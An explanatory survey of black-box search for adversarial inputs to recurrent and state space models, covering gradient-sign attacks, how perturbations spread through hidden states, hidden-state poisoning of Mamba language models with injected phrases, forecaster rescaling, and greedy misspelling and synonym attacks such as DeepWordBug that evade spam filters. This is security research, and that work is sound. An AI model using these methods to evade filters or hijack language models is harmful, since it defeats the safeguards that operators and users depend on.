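# Black-box search for adversarial inputs to recurrent sequence models

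## Recurrent models, adversarial inputs and what an attacker can query

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences such as sentences, recordings, sensor traces and event logs. It takes in one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next as its memory of the sequence so far. Like other neural networks, recurrent networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the model's output becomes wrong although the correct answer has not changed. For example, a model might classify a hostile film review as favourable after one word is misspelt, even though a human reader would still recognise it as hostile.

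An attacker looks for adversarial inputs to get a message past a filter, and a developer looks for them to find the failures first. In both cases, the model being tested is called the victim model. Work on evading spam filters goes back to at least 2004, according to the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST (2025). *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) adapted earlier methods, built mostly for image classifiers, to recurrent networks. Those methods need the model's parameters, whereas a black-box searcher only sends an input, reads the output, changes the input and tries again. Sending one input and reading its output counts as one query.

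### How a recurrent model works

At step t the model combines the new element x_t with the previous hidden state h_{t−1}:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), starting from h_0 = 0.

In the simplest design, f multiplies x_t and h_{t−1} each by its own weight matrix, adds the results and maps each number into a fixed range, often with the tanh function. Because the model uses the same f at every step, it can handle sequences of any length. The drawback is that every step overwrites the whole state, so information from step 3 is still present at step 300 only if it has lasted through 297 updates.

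Most successful recurrent models use gates to get round this. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current input and the previous state, and that scales how much of something passes through. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, set out the two standard designs. The LSTM (long short-term memory) unit keeps a separate memory cell. A forget gate scales the cell's old content, an input gate scales the new content, and the unit adds the two; an output gate then sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) has no separate cell. Its update gate z mixes old and new directly,

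h_t = (1 − z)·h_{t−1} + z·(new candidate),

while a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. If z stays at 0.01, a GRU unit still holds about 37% of its original content after a hundred steps, so a change to an early element can reach the output at the end. Chung and colleagues found both gated designs clearly better than the plain tanh unit on raw speech, but could not separate LSTM from GRU.

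Transformers, which process all positions in a sequence together, have largely displaced recurrent networks in language work. In time-series classification, however, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) see no dominant type of model and count recurrent networks among the popular choices (*Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*).

### One label or a whole sequence

The film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked returns a single label, "positive" or "negative", so a wrong output is the other label. The classifier turns each word into 128 numbers (a word embedding), runs an LSTM over them, averages the results across the review and gives a probability to each label.

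Other recurrent models return a sequence, which can be partly wrong. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system built on LSTMs. DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames a second and returns a probability for every character in each frame, and a decoder then assembles the text. If an attack changes the transcript from "test sentence" to "test sentense", the output is wrong, but Carlini and Wagner point out that the misspelling is of little use to an attacker. They counted an attack as successful only when the transcript exactly matched a chosen phrase. Papernot and colleagues used a looser rule for sequence outputs, which requires the output only to come within a tolerance Δ of the attacker's target sequence. The same attack on the same model can score very differently under the two rules.

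Translation is harder still, because a sentence has many correct translations and because a change to the source may call for a different one. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, give the example of turning "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly". A translator that follows the change has made no mistake. Their criterion is that an attack should keep the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation, and they put numbers on both halves. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and the altered source, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let d_tgt be the share of its similarity to a reference translation that the output loses because of the attack, set to zero if the output gets no worse. The attack succeeds when

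s_src + d_tgt > 1,

that is, when it has damaged the translation more than it has damaged the source.

This test can reverse the ranking of attacks. Michel and colleagues tried three word-replacement attacks, all of which used the translator's gradients, and measured similarity by overlapping runs of characters. On an LSTM translator from French to English, allowing any replacement word damaged the output most, with a loss of 25.6%, but left the source only 74.3% similar to the original, for a sum just under 1. Swapping letters inside a word caused a slightly smaller loss, 23.6%, but kept the source 86.6% similar, for a sum of 1.10. Only part of that advantage comes from choosing misspelt words outside the translator's fixed vocabulary, since letter swaps still scored 1.08 on a version that splits words into smaller pieces.

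### The search problem and the allowed changes

Write F(x) for the victim's output on input x. For a model that returns a label, the searcher wants the altered input x' that solves

minimise d(x, x') such that F(x') ≠ F(x) and x' lies in A(x),

where d measures the size of the change and A(x) is the set of allowed changes to x. Papernot and colleagues state the problem in roughly this form and note that an exact solution is often out of reach for deep networks, so every practical method approximates. A common variant fixes the budget in advance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, specify a set of allowed perturbations and look inside it for the one that hurts the model most.

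Because the condition F(x') ≠ F(x) does not involve the correct answer, it also holds when the change to the input has altered that answer and the model has rightly changed its output. Only the choice of A(x) can keep the correct answer fixed, and what belongs in A(x) depends on the kind of data.

Words come from a finite dictionary, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount. Papernot and colleagues restricted replacements to real dictionary words, but the resulting sentences did not always make sense. One successful attack begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Michel and colleagues restricted replacements to a word's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, but the French for "Why do this?" still became "interrogate do this?".

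Human readers can see changes to characters but can often still understand the text, as when "Pourquoi" is misspelled "Puorquoi". An attack is usually allowed to swap characters inside a word, but only in a limited number of words.

Audio gives an attacker far more values to adjust. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 samples a second, each a 16-bit number, so a five-second clip has 80,000 samples. Carlini and Wagner compared the peak loudness of the added noise with that of the recording. On average, the noise was 31 decibels quieter, so its peak amplitude was about 3% of the recording's.

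Sensor readings are numeric, as pixels are, but the limits on the size of a change that work for images work poorly for time series. A change that is invisible in a photograph shows up as a jagged edge on a plotted line. Sokerin and colleagues therefore argue that time series need more than a numerical limit. They train a second model to distinguish attacked series from clean ones, and penalise the attack when that model can detect it.

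Event logs must follow the strictest rules. In predictive process monitoring, a model uses the activities recorded so far to forecast the outcome of a business case, such as a loan application. *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (2024) notes that a minor edit to the activity sequence can produce a case that regulations or the process itself rule out. For example, swapping two adjacent entries might put the payout before the approval. The paper's method instead alters a compressed representation learned from real cases, so that the modified log stays close to logs that occur in practice. NIST reports the same difficulty in network security, where attacks adapted from continuous data produce inputs that could not exist.

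### Levels of access

| Access | What the attacker works with | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The victim's parameters and gradients | A speech recogniser whose code and weights anyone can download |
| Score-based | The victim's output with its confidence | A web service that answers "negative, 92%" to a pasted review |
| Label-only | The victim's final answer and nothing else | A mail provider that puts a message in the inbox or in the spam folder |
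| Transfer from a substitute | A model of the attacker's own that imitates the victim | A spammer who tests drafts on a home-made filter before sending one |

Black-box search against the victim model itself is mainly either score-based or label-only. The difference is large in practice because a searcher who sees the model's confidence fall from 92% to 88% knows the change was worth keeping, while one who sees only the label can't detect progress until it flips. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued that label-only search is the realistic case because deployed systems rarely expose their scores. They also count a bare transcript from a speech recogniser as a final decision, like a label.

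To train a substitute model, an attacker needs either data resembling the victim's training data or enough queries to label a training set with the victim's answers. The attacker can then run white-box methods on the substitute, though the resulting inputs may not fool the victim. This approach has worked outside the laboratory. NIST records that researchers evaded ProofPoint's email protection system with the help of a shadow model they had trained.

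NIST uses the term grey-box for the range between full knowledge of a model and none, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Some intermediate methods for recurrent models compute no gradients but read the hidden state after every step. An outsider cannot read that state, so these methods are not black-box, even if their papers' titles suggest they are.

### Goals and measures

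A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces one chosen wrong output, such as a particular sentence in a transcript, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. With only two labels, the goals are the same, since a review no longer labelled "negative" must be labelled "positive". The goals differ more as the number of possible outputs grows, and for speech that number is enormous.

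The success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. With white-box access, Carlini and Wagner aimed each of 100 recordings at ten different phrases, and all 1,000 attempts succeeded. If the model already misclassifies some inputs, the rate depends on how those are counted. Papernot and colleagues' review classifier was right on 78% of its test reviews. An attack that flipped half of those would have a success rate of 50% if the misclassified reviews were excluded, 39% if they counted as failures and 61% if they counted as successes.

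Perturbation size is the distance d between the original and the altered input. For numerical data it is usually a norm, such as the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or the Euclidean norm, which combines all the changes into one length. For text it is more often the number or share of words changed. Papernot and colleagues, again with white-box access, flipped the model's classification of all 2,000 of their training reviews by replacing an average of 9 words out of 71, or about 13%. A reader is likely to notice that many changes, so a success rate means little without the perturbation size.

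The third measure is the query count. Each query takes time and may cost money, and a long run of near-identical inputs may attract attention. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but this figure comes from the general literature, not from work on recurrent models in particular. White-box studies tend to report iterations or run time instead. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 gradient steps, and one adversarial recording took about an hour to produce on a single graphics card.

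Success rate is also uninformative for some methods. Brendel and colleagues start from an input that the model already gets wrong and then shrink its difference from the original input, so the attack counts as successful from the start. For such methods, the useful measure is the size of the difference that remains after a given number of queries.

### The gradient-sign attacks

White-box attacks based on the sign of the gradient are the usual yardstick for black-box search. Training a model means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct answer. An attacker can turn this round and adjust the input to raise L. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does so in one step:

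x' = x + ε·sign(∇L).

The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the loss rises as each input value rises. Taking the sign of each entry discards its size, so every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down.

A toy recurrent model has a single number as its hidden state, with h_t = −0.5·h_{t−1} + x_t, and raises an alarm if h_3 is above zero. The three sensor readings (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) give the states 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so the alarm correctly goes off. In terms of the readings, h_3 = 0.25·x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + x_3, and the gradient of the standard logistic loss with respect to them is about (−0.12, +0.24, −0.48). Moving each reading by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.2). The states become 0.3, 0.55 and −0.075, and the alarm does not go off.

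No reading moved by more than 0.1, yet the final state fell by 0.175 because all three changes lowered it. Goodfellow and colleagues made this effect the core of their explanation of adversarial inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output can shift by ε·m·n, which grows with the length of the input while the largest single change stays at ε. A real recurrent network is not linear, and its gradient passes back through every later time step, but the formula is the same.

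In the toy example, each of the three readings can go up or down by 0.1, which gives eight patterns. Only two of them silence the alarm, and a black-box attacker could test all eight with eight queries. A hundred readings allow about 10^30 patterns, which is too many to try. An attacker with access to the gradient can compute a good pattern in one backward pass, but a black-box attacker has to find one from a limited number of outputs.

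In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which moves the input toward that answer (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). FGSM is designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016). In the toy example, any ε above 0.057 would have been enough.

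Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + α·sign(∇L(x_k))).

Here k counts rounds of the attack, not time steps of the sequence, and Π moves the result to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the allowed set. Repeating the step gains nothing on the toy model, because the gradient's signs never change. On a curved loss they do change, so the initial direction may be wrong partway through the attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found that the loss levelled off at similar values each time. This led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, though their evidence comes from image classifiers.

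The meaning of ε varies between studies. In FGSM it bounds the total change. In the iterated version given by Sokerin and colleagues, it is the size of one step, with no projection afterwards, so twenty steps can change a reading by as much as 20ε.

Both formulas require numerical inputs that can take any value. Papernot and colleagues note that FGSM works on recurrent networks as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous, as they are for audio and sensor data. Text is discrete. Adding ε·sign(∇L) to a word's embedding generally produces a point that doesn't correspond to any word, so even an attacker who knows every model parameter still has to search the dictionary for a replacement.

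## How a small change spreads through the hidden state

In a recurrent model, the hidden state carries a change made at step k into every later step, whereas a changed pixel enters an image classifier's computation only once. An attacker therefore has to choose where to make a change as well as what change to make. An edit that flips the output when made at one position can have almost no effect at another.

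### A product of derivatives

Suppose the attacker adds a small amount δ to x_k. To first order, h_k moves by B_k·δ, where B_k is the derivative of h_k with respect to x_k. Each later step multiplies that movement by J_t, the derivative of the new state h_t with respect to the old state h_{t−1}. At the final step T the movement is

Δh_T ≈ J_T · J_{T−1} ··· J_{k+1} · B_k · δ.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this product because training gradients travel back through the same matrices. In a plain recurrent network, J_t combines the recurrent weight matrix W with the slope of the squashing function (tanh, for example) at the current state. If W stretches no vector by more than a factor λ, and the slope never exceeds γ, then

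|Δh_T| ≤ (λγ)^{T−k} · |B_k·δ|.

For tanh, γ is 1, so a network with λ below 1 damps every change exponentially. With λ above 1, a change can grow but doesn't always, because the slope of tanh drops towards 0 as a unit nears its limit, and the change may point in a direction that W shrinks.

The toy alarm from the previous section, h_t = −0.5·h_{t−1} + x_t, has a single unit, and each J_t is −0.5. With ten readings, a change to the first goes through nine steps, which multiply it by (−0.5)^9 ≈ −0.002. Raising x_1 by 0.1 therefore lowers h_10 by about 0.0002, whereas raising x_10 by 0.1 raises h_10 by 0.1. To get the same effect through x_1, the attacker would have to lower x_1 by about 51.

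Fading also limits attacks that change every reading. Moving all ten readings by 0.1, each in the more harmful direction, shifts h_10 by 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), which is just under 0.2. With a hundred readings, the shift is still just under 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues described a shift of ε·m·n, which gives attacks on long inputs an advantage. That advantage disappears here because the average weight m shrinks as n grows. If the factor per step were 1, the unit would keep a running total and a hundred readings could shift it by 10. If the factor were 1.1, a change made nine steps back would have grown to 2.4 times its original size.

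In a nonlinear unit, the factor by which each step multiplies a small change depends on the state. If h_t = tanh(2·h_{t−1}) with no further input, a state that starts at 0.01 climbs to about 0.96 in ten steps, while one that starts at −0.01 falls to about −0.96, so a difference of 0.02 grows to about 1.9. Once the state has settled near 0.96, the factor is about 0.17, and a new change of 0.02 shrinks to almost nothing within a few steps. Pascanu and colleagues call such resting points attractors, and they show that a small change can have a large effect when it pushes the state across the boundary between the regions that lead to two different attractors.

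A change that shrinks to 0.2% of its original strength barely moves a confidence score and almost never flips a label, so a black-box search mostly wastes its queries on the position where the change was made. Some methods therefore look for the influential time steps first, for instance by tree search.

### What gates preserve

Gates change the product by adding a path along which the old state passes through almost untouched. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derives the exact derivative for a network that mixes old and new content through a gate g_t, much as the GRU does:

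J_t = (1 − g_t)·I + g_t·D_t·W + G_t.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and D_t holds the slopes of the squashing function. The first term carries the old change forward. The second is the plain network's derivative, scaled down by the gate. G_t appears because the gate depends on the state, so a change in the state also alters how much of it the model overwrites.

If the gate stays at 0.01, as in the earlier GRU example, the first term alone preserves about 91% of a change over nine steps, compared with 0.2% in the toy alarm. But the gate also depends on the current input. If a later element raises g_t to 0.9, the first term passes on only a tenth of the change at that step.

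Livi studies training, but the formula also suggests two kinds of attack. An attacker can put a change where the gates will retain it, or alter an element that controls the gates so that the model loses information it needs.

### Early and late changes in control agents

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing on four agents from the Dreamer family. Each agent has a recurrent world model, a learned simulation it uses to predict what will happen next. The agents receive camera images, keep a hidden state and choose an action at every frame.

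Zhang and colleagues used two white-box attacks, FGSM and ten-step PGD, with five different goals. Three goals disturb the agent's choice of actions or its estimate of how well things are going, and two disturb the hidden state and its predicted course. In the timing test, which used four simulated control tasks, they perturbed every frame, only the first half of an episode, only the second half, or every second, fourth or sixth frame.

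The table gives scores for two of the agents, averaged over the five attack goals, with random noise for comparison. Each score is the agent's return averaged over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.12 and divided by 1,000, so a higher score means a more robust agent.

| Frames perturbed | R2-Dreamer, attacked | R2-Dreamer, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacked | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
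| All | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| First half | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Every 2nd | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Every 4th | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Every 6th | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Perturbing the first half of the episode did more damage than perturbing the second, although both halves have the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that stay in the hidden state after the attack stops. That is plausible, but the test does not separate this effect from lasting changes in the simulated robot's physical state. An agent that has knocked its robot off balance by mid-episode will keep losing points even if its hidden state recovers at once.

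In the sparse attacks, perturbing every second frame still did a lot of damage, but perturbing every fourth gave scores close to those for random noise. This suggests that three clean frames in a row undo most of the damage, though part of the difference must come from perturbing fewer frames.

In the main experiments, which perturbed every frame, attacks designed to move the hidden state also rarely did the most harm. The two goals aimed at the hidden state were the most damaging in only 8 of 80 pairings of agent and task. Lowering the agent's value estimate or making its choice of action more random was the most damaging in 60.

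An attacker who cannot access the victim's gradients may still be able to use another agent's. On one reaching task, the other three agents scored about a quarter of the maximum when given images that Zhang and colleagues had perturbed to attack Dreamer-InfoNCE.

### State space models

State space models, a newer family of recurrent designs, drop the squashing function from the state update:

h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t.

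In most of them A_t is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so each number in the state shrinks by its own factor before the model adds the new input. An early design called S4 uses the same A and B at every step. Mamba, the best-known successor, computes them from the current element. It derives a positive step size Δ_t from x_t and sets A_t = exp(Δ_t·A), where A is negative. The step size therefore acts as a gate. If A is −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and a step size of 3 keeps 5%.

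*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that within one layer, an element's influence on a later output falls at least exponentially with distance, because the entries of A_t are below 1. The largest entry of A_t sets the rate, so an entry very close to 1 can still preserve a change for a long time.

They then tested the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by feeding each image to the model as a sequence of 1,024 pixels and adding random noise to the start or end. Noise on the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, which is close to guessing, while noise on the first 32 left it at 66%. RWKV, another recurrent design used for language models, fell from 47% to 15% with noise at the end and stayed at 47% with noise at the start. A transformer lost more accuracy from early noise,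 falling from 58% to 45%, than from late noise, which left it at 54%. These tests required no search or access to the models' internals.

Late changes mattered most for the image classifier and early ones for the Dreamer agents, but the two results are compatible. The classifier gives a single answer right after the last pixel, so no clean input remains to help it recover from a late change. A control agent acts at every frame, so its early mistakes affect what happens later. An attacker therefore needs to know when the model produces its output, as well as how quickly earlier inputs stop affecting its hidden state.

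The recency effect can also be much weaker than in the pixel test. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) reports influence scores for a Mamba language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The average score was 282 for prompts with the critical information at the end and 254 for prompts with it at the front, a difference of 11%.

In S4, a changed element alters only what the model adds to the state, but in Mamba, whose matrices depend on the input, it also alters how much of the old state survives. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) finds that fixed matrices like S4's bound the output error, while models with input-dependent matrices may suffer "error explosion".

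### Poisoning the hidden state of Mamba

If one element can make Mamba discard its old state, an attacker can try to do so on purpose. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, insert a short phrase into a long prompt to overwrite what the model has stored. Their argument uses the same kind of product as before. If each token in the phrase multiplies the old state by at most ρ, with ρ below 1, then at most a share ρ^L survives L tokens. The newly written content outweighs the old state once

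ρ^L · ‖h‖ < m,

where ‖h‖ is the size of the old state and m is the largest contribution that one of these tokens can write. With ρ = 0.5 and an old state 50 times larger than m, six tokens are enough. Whether a trained model's vocabulary contains tokens that shrink the state this strongly is an empirical matter.

Le Mercier and colleagues built a memory test from 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers to measure the damage. In the main runs, the prompt contains one target abstract, the inserted phrase and six unrelated abstracts, followed by true-or-false questions about the target. The correct answers do not change, since the target abstract is still in the prompt. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect.

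Seven hand-written phrases, modelled on known prompt injections (text that poses as instructions or as part of the conversation), lowered the average score of Mamba-2.8b from 0.242 to 0.091. This is a 62% drop, but the starting score was low, and plain accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%. Five of the seven phrases had a statistically significant effect, each causing a drop of 5 to 8 percentage points. This zero-shot attack involves no search. The attacker writes a phrase and inserts it, without using gradients or feedback from the model.

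An instruction to forget is only part of why the phrases work. A harmless phrase, written as a finished answer stating that the model had kept the earlier content, still lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points. A matching phrase stating that the content was gone lowered it by 7.5.

The comparison with transformers is less conclusive. Pythia-2.8b, trained on the same data as Mamba, did not get worse on average, but its score was already close to zero. SmolLM3-3B stayed near a perfect score, but its developers had fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no comparable open Mamba model. They base their claim that recurrence is the cause more on the mechanism than on these scores.

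Attention layers seem to offer some protection. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention, stayed near-perfect under all seven phrases. But a prefix combining several of the same tricks made it easier to hijack with injected instructions, raising the attack's success value from 0.49 to 0.74. The same prefix raised that value from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer, so overwritten memory can't be the whole explanation. The poisoning attack has since prompted work on detection, including *SpectralGuard* (2026).

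### Searches for poisoning phrases

Le Mercier and colleagues also searched for stronger phrases, mostly with access that an outsider would not have. They built six-token phrases greedily, trying 1,000 random tokens at each position and keeping the best. They describe this as a hard-label black-box scenario, but the search ranks tokens by comparing hidden states, which a label-only attacker cannot see.

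A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates a small population of phrases, used the same signal and up to 100,000 queries per run. Its phrases overwrote the first layer's state almost completely, but most did less damage than the hand-written ones. When the search instead targeted the size of the activations in a middle layer, its best phrase beat six of the seven hand-written ones. Overwriting the first layer's state is therefore not enough to make a phrase effective, and a black-box attacker can't observe either signal.

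Another search used only the model's outputs. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, proposed each phrase based on how earlier ones had scored on the memory test. Against Mamba-2, 37 of 95 phrases brought the score down to 0, but the score without any attack was already low, at 0.117, or about 56% accuracy. Against the original Mamba, the search tried 146 phrases, and the best valid one lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%, about the same as the best hand-written phrases. Each score is based on the answers to many questions, so the search used far more queries than phrases.

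Another 38 phrases in the Mamba search appeared highly successful only because of a bug. The code that read the answers cut the first letter off "True" and "False", so correct answers counted as wrong. The search followed only a score, so it could not separate this bug from a real weakness in the model. Any search that works this way can have the same problem.

This appears to be the only published output-only search aimed specifically at Mamba language models, and there appears to be none against RWKV or xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM. There is partial evidence for image classifiers. Qi and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks, against five state space designs, including Mamba. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from between 70% and 79% to below 1% for all five. However, only one of the four attacks, Square, is a score-based search. The other three use gradients, and Qi and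 colleagues do not report how many of the failures Square could have found alone.

### Forecasters attacked without the model

In forecasting, a state space model can also amplify changes. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analyse a forecaster called Spacetime. They show that when one of its state matrices has a growth factor above 1, the upper bound on the damage from a small change grows exponentially with the length of the input window or of the forecast, depending on which matrix is unstable. In some small linear forecasters they trained, the matrix that processes the input had a growth factor of 1.04 to 1.06 per step. At 1.05, a change grows about sixtyfold over 84 steps.

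The second attack needs no knowledge of the model, no gradients and no queries. In the main example, a model predicts 12 hours of electricity use from the previous 84. A monitor raises an alarm if the forecast differs from the true values by more than a threshold τ, and the attacker wants to cause as much error as possible without setting it off.

The attack relies on the forecast growing and shrinking roughly in proportion to the input. Let r be the ratio of the forecast's size to the input's size. A good forecast is about as large as the true values, so the attacker can estimate r from data alone. For a near-perfect forecaster, the attacker rescales the whole input window until

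size of attacked input = (size of true future values ± (τ − s)) / r,

where s is a safety margin. If the input has size 2,000, the true future values have size 1,000 and τ − s is 100, then r is 0.5 and the attacker scales the input up or down by 10%. The formula does require the true future values, which an attacker on a live system would have to predict.

On 50 windows of electricity data, rescaling the input produced errors in the same range as white-box PGD with small and moderate step sizes. Anand and Pappas also report larger errors from rescaling than from PGD on three other datasets, but PGD was sometimes a weak baseline. On daily US births, PGD raised the mean error only from 379.1 to 379.5, while rescaling raised it to 922. San Francisco traffic is a better test because PGD raised the error substantially there, from 0.012 to 0.069. Rescaling raised it to 0.261.

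Anand and Pappas use adversarial training to harden the forecaster against gradient attacks. The rescaling attack, however, relies only on the forecast being roughly proportional to the input, so it could also work on a forecaster with no hidden state.

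## Greedy search that ranks positions and changes them one at a time

This search requires score-based access, which means the attacker can read the text classifier's confidence. To find which words matter, the attacker hides one word at a time, records how much the confidence changes, and ranks the positions by the size of that change. The attacker then edits the words in ranked order, starting with the highest, until the label flips. The search is greedy because it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never reconsiders it.

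*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, an attack of this kind designed for recurrent classifiers.

### Scores that follow the reading order

Let F be the victim's confidence in its original label for a text x_1 … x_n. DeepWordBug can rank the words by any of four scores:

replace-1(x_i) = F(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_n) − F(x_1, …, unknown, …, x_n)

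head(x_i) = F(x_1, …, x_i) − F(x_1, …, x_{i−1})

tail(x_i) = F(x_i, …, x_n) − F(x_{i+1}, …, x_n)

combined(x_i) = head(x_i) + λ·tail(x_i)

"Unknown" is the placeholder that a word-based model uses for any word outside its vocabulary, and λ is a weight that the attacker chooses. The head score measures how much the confidence rises when a recurrent model, reading in order, reaches word i. It ignores later words, so Gao and colleagues added the tail score, which measures what word i contributes to the words after it.

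Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent model can produce all the head scores in one forward pass, because its hidden state after word i already summarises the first i words. This works only if the model processes text in one direction and the attacker can see its output after every word. An attacker who sees only the final output has to send each prefix as a separate query.

### A six-word example

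Suppose a classifier labels "Great cast but a dull script" as negative with a confidence of 0.92, and gives an empty text 0.50. With invented confidences for the partial sentences and λ = 1, the scores might be:

| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.02 | −0.42 |
| cast | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| but | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
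| dull | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| script | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Replace-1 takes seven queries, one for the intact sentence and one for hiding each of the six words in turn. The head and tail scores also take seven each, counting the empty text. The combined score takes 12, because the head and tail scores both use the full sentence and the empty text.

All four scores rank "dull" first and "but" second, though the tail score does so only by a small margin, because "but" has nothing to contrast with once "Great cast" is removed.

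The attacker now misspells "dull" as "dxll" and queries again. The confidence is 0.55, so the label stays negative. Misspelling "but" as "bxt" as well lowers the confidence to 0.38 and changes the label to positive, although a human would still read the review as a complaint about the script. The whole attack takes nine queries with the replace-1 ranking. For a 200-word review, the ranking alone would take 201 queries.

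DeepWordBug edits a word by swapping two adjacent letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. Nearly all of these edits produce a string outside the vocabulary, which the model converts to "unknown", so the choice of edit hardly matters. In one spam email, changing "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands" lowered the spam score from 1.00 to 0.14.

The published algorithm also doesn't query the victim model between edits. It changes the top-ranked words until it reaches a fixed edit budget. Only the ranking requires queries, but the attack may keep misspelling words after the label has flipped.

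### Results on a word-level LSTM

Gao and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM, which reads text forwards and backwards, on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions, encyclopaedia entries and email. They allowed 30 one-letter edits per text. For comparison, they misspelt words chosen at random and words with the largest gradients, which require white-box access to compute. They also attacked a convolutional network that takes in characters instead of words. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy.

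| Choice of words or characters | Access | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 7% | 11% |
| Largest gradient | White-box | 16% | 22% |
| Replace-1 | Score-based | 63% | 49% |
| Head | Score-based | 44% | 11% |
| Tail | Score-based | 68% | 32% |
| Combined | Score-based | 64% | 30% |

The 68% drop that Gao and colleagues report is therefore the result for the tail score. The drops are relative, so a fall from 90.5% to 21.3% on AG's News, a set of short news items, counts as 76%.

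Thirty edits is a generous allowance for short texts. The AG's News items average 41 words, so the attack can misspell about three-quarters of the words in a typical item. Random misspellings still left accuracy at 89.3%, a surprisingly small loss if the model could no longer recognize most of the words. The result on the Enron emails is more impressive because they average 190 words, so 30 edits change only about 16% of the text. Choosing the edits with the tail score still cut accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%.

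The gradient baseline may be better than its average suggests. Its listed accuracy of 48.5% on AG's News would be a drop of 46%, but the published results give the drop as 10%. If the accuracy is right, the average drop should be about 21%. That is still far below the search scores, probably because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a word's embedding, while a misspelling replaces the embedding with the one for "unknown", which is the change Replace-1 measures.

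It is less clear why the tail score did so much better than the head score. In an LSTM that reads only forwards, later words can overwrite the effect of an early one, and only the tail score reflects this. But this LSTM also reads backwards, which should even out the difference. On the convolutional network, replace-1 beat both order-based scores, which suggests that order-based scores suit recurrent models better, although the two models also differ in their inputs.

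Any misspelling also made the spam filter more likely to classify an email as spam, because about 70% of the unknown words in the Enron data occurred in spam. Random edits cut the filter's accuracy by 30%, more than the gradient baseline did. Gao and colleagues found it easier to make a genuine email look like spam than to make spam look genuine, which is what a spammer would want to do.

### From misspellings to synonyms

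Later greedy attacks replaced words with synonyms, which a spellchecker does not catch. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented the best known of these, TextFooler, which also needs score-based access. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn and scoring the effect. If a deletion alone flips the label, it adds the new label's gain in confidence to that word's score. It then works down the list, skipping common function words such as "the".

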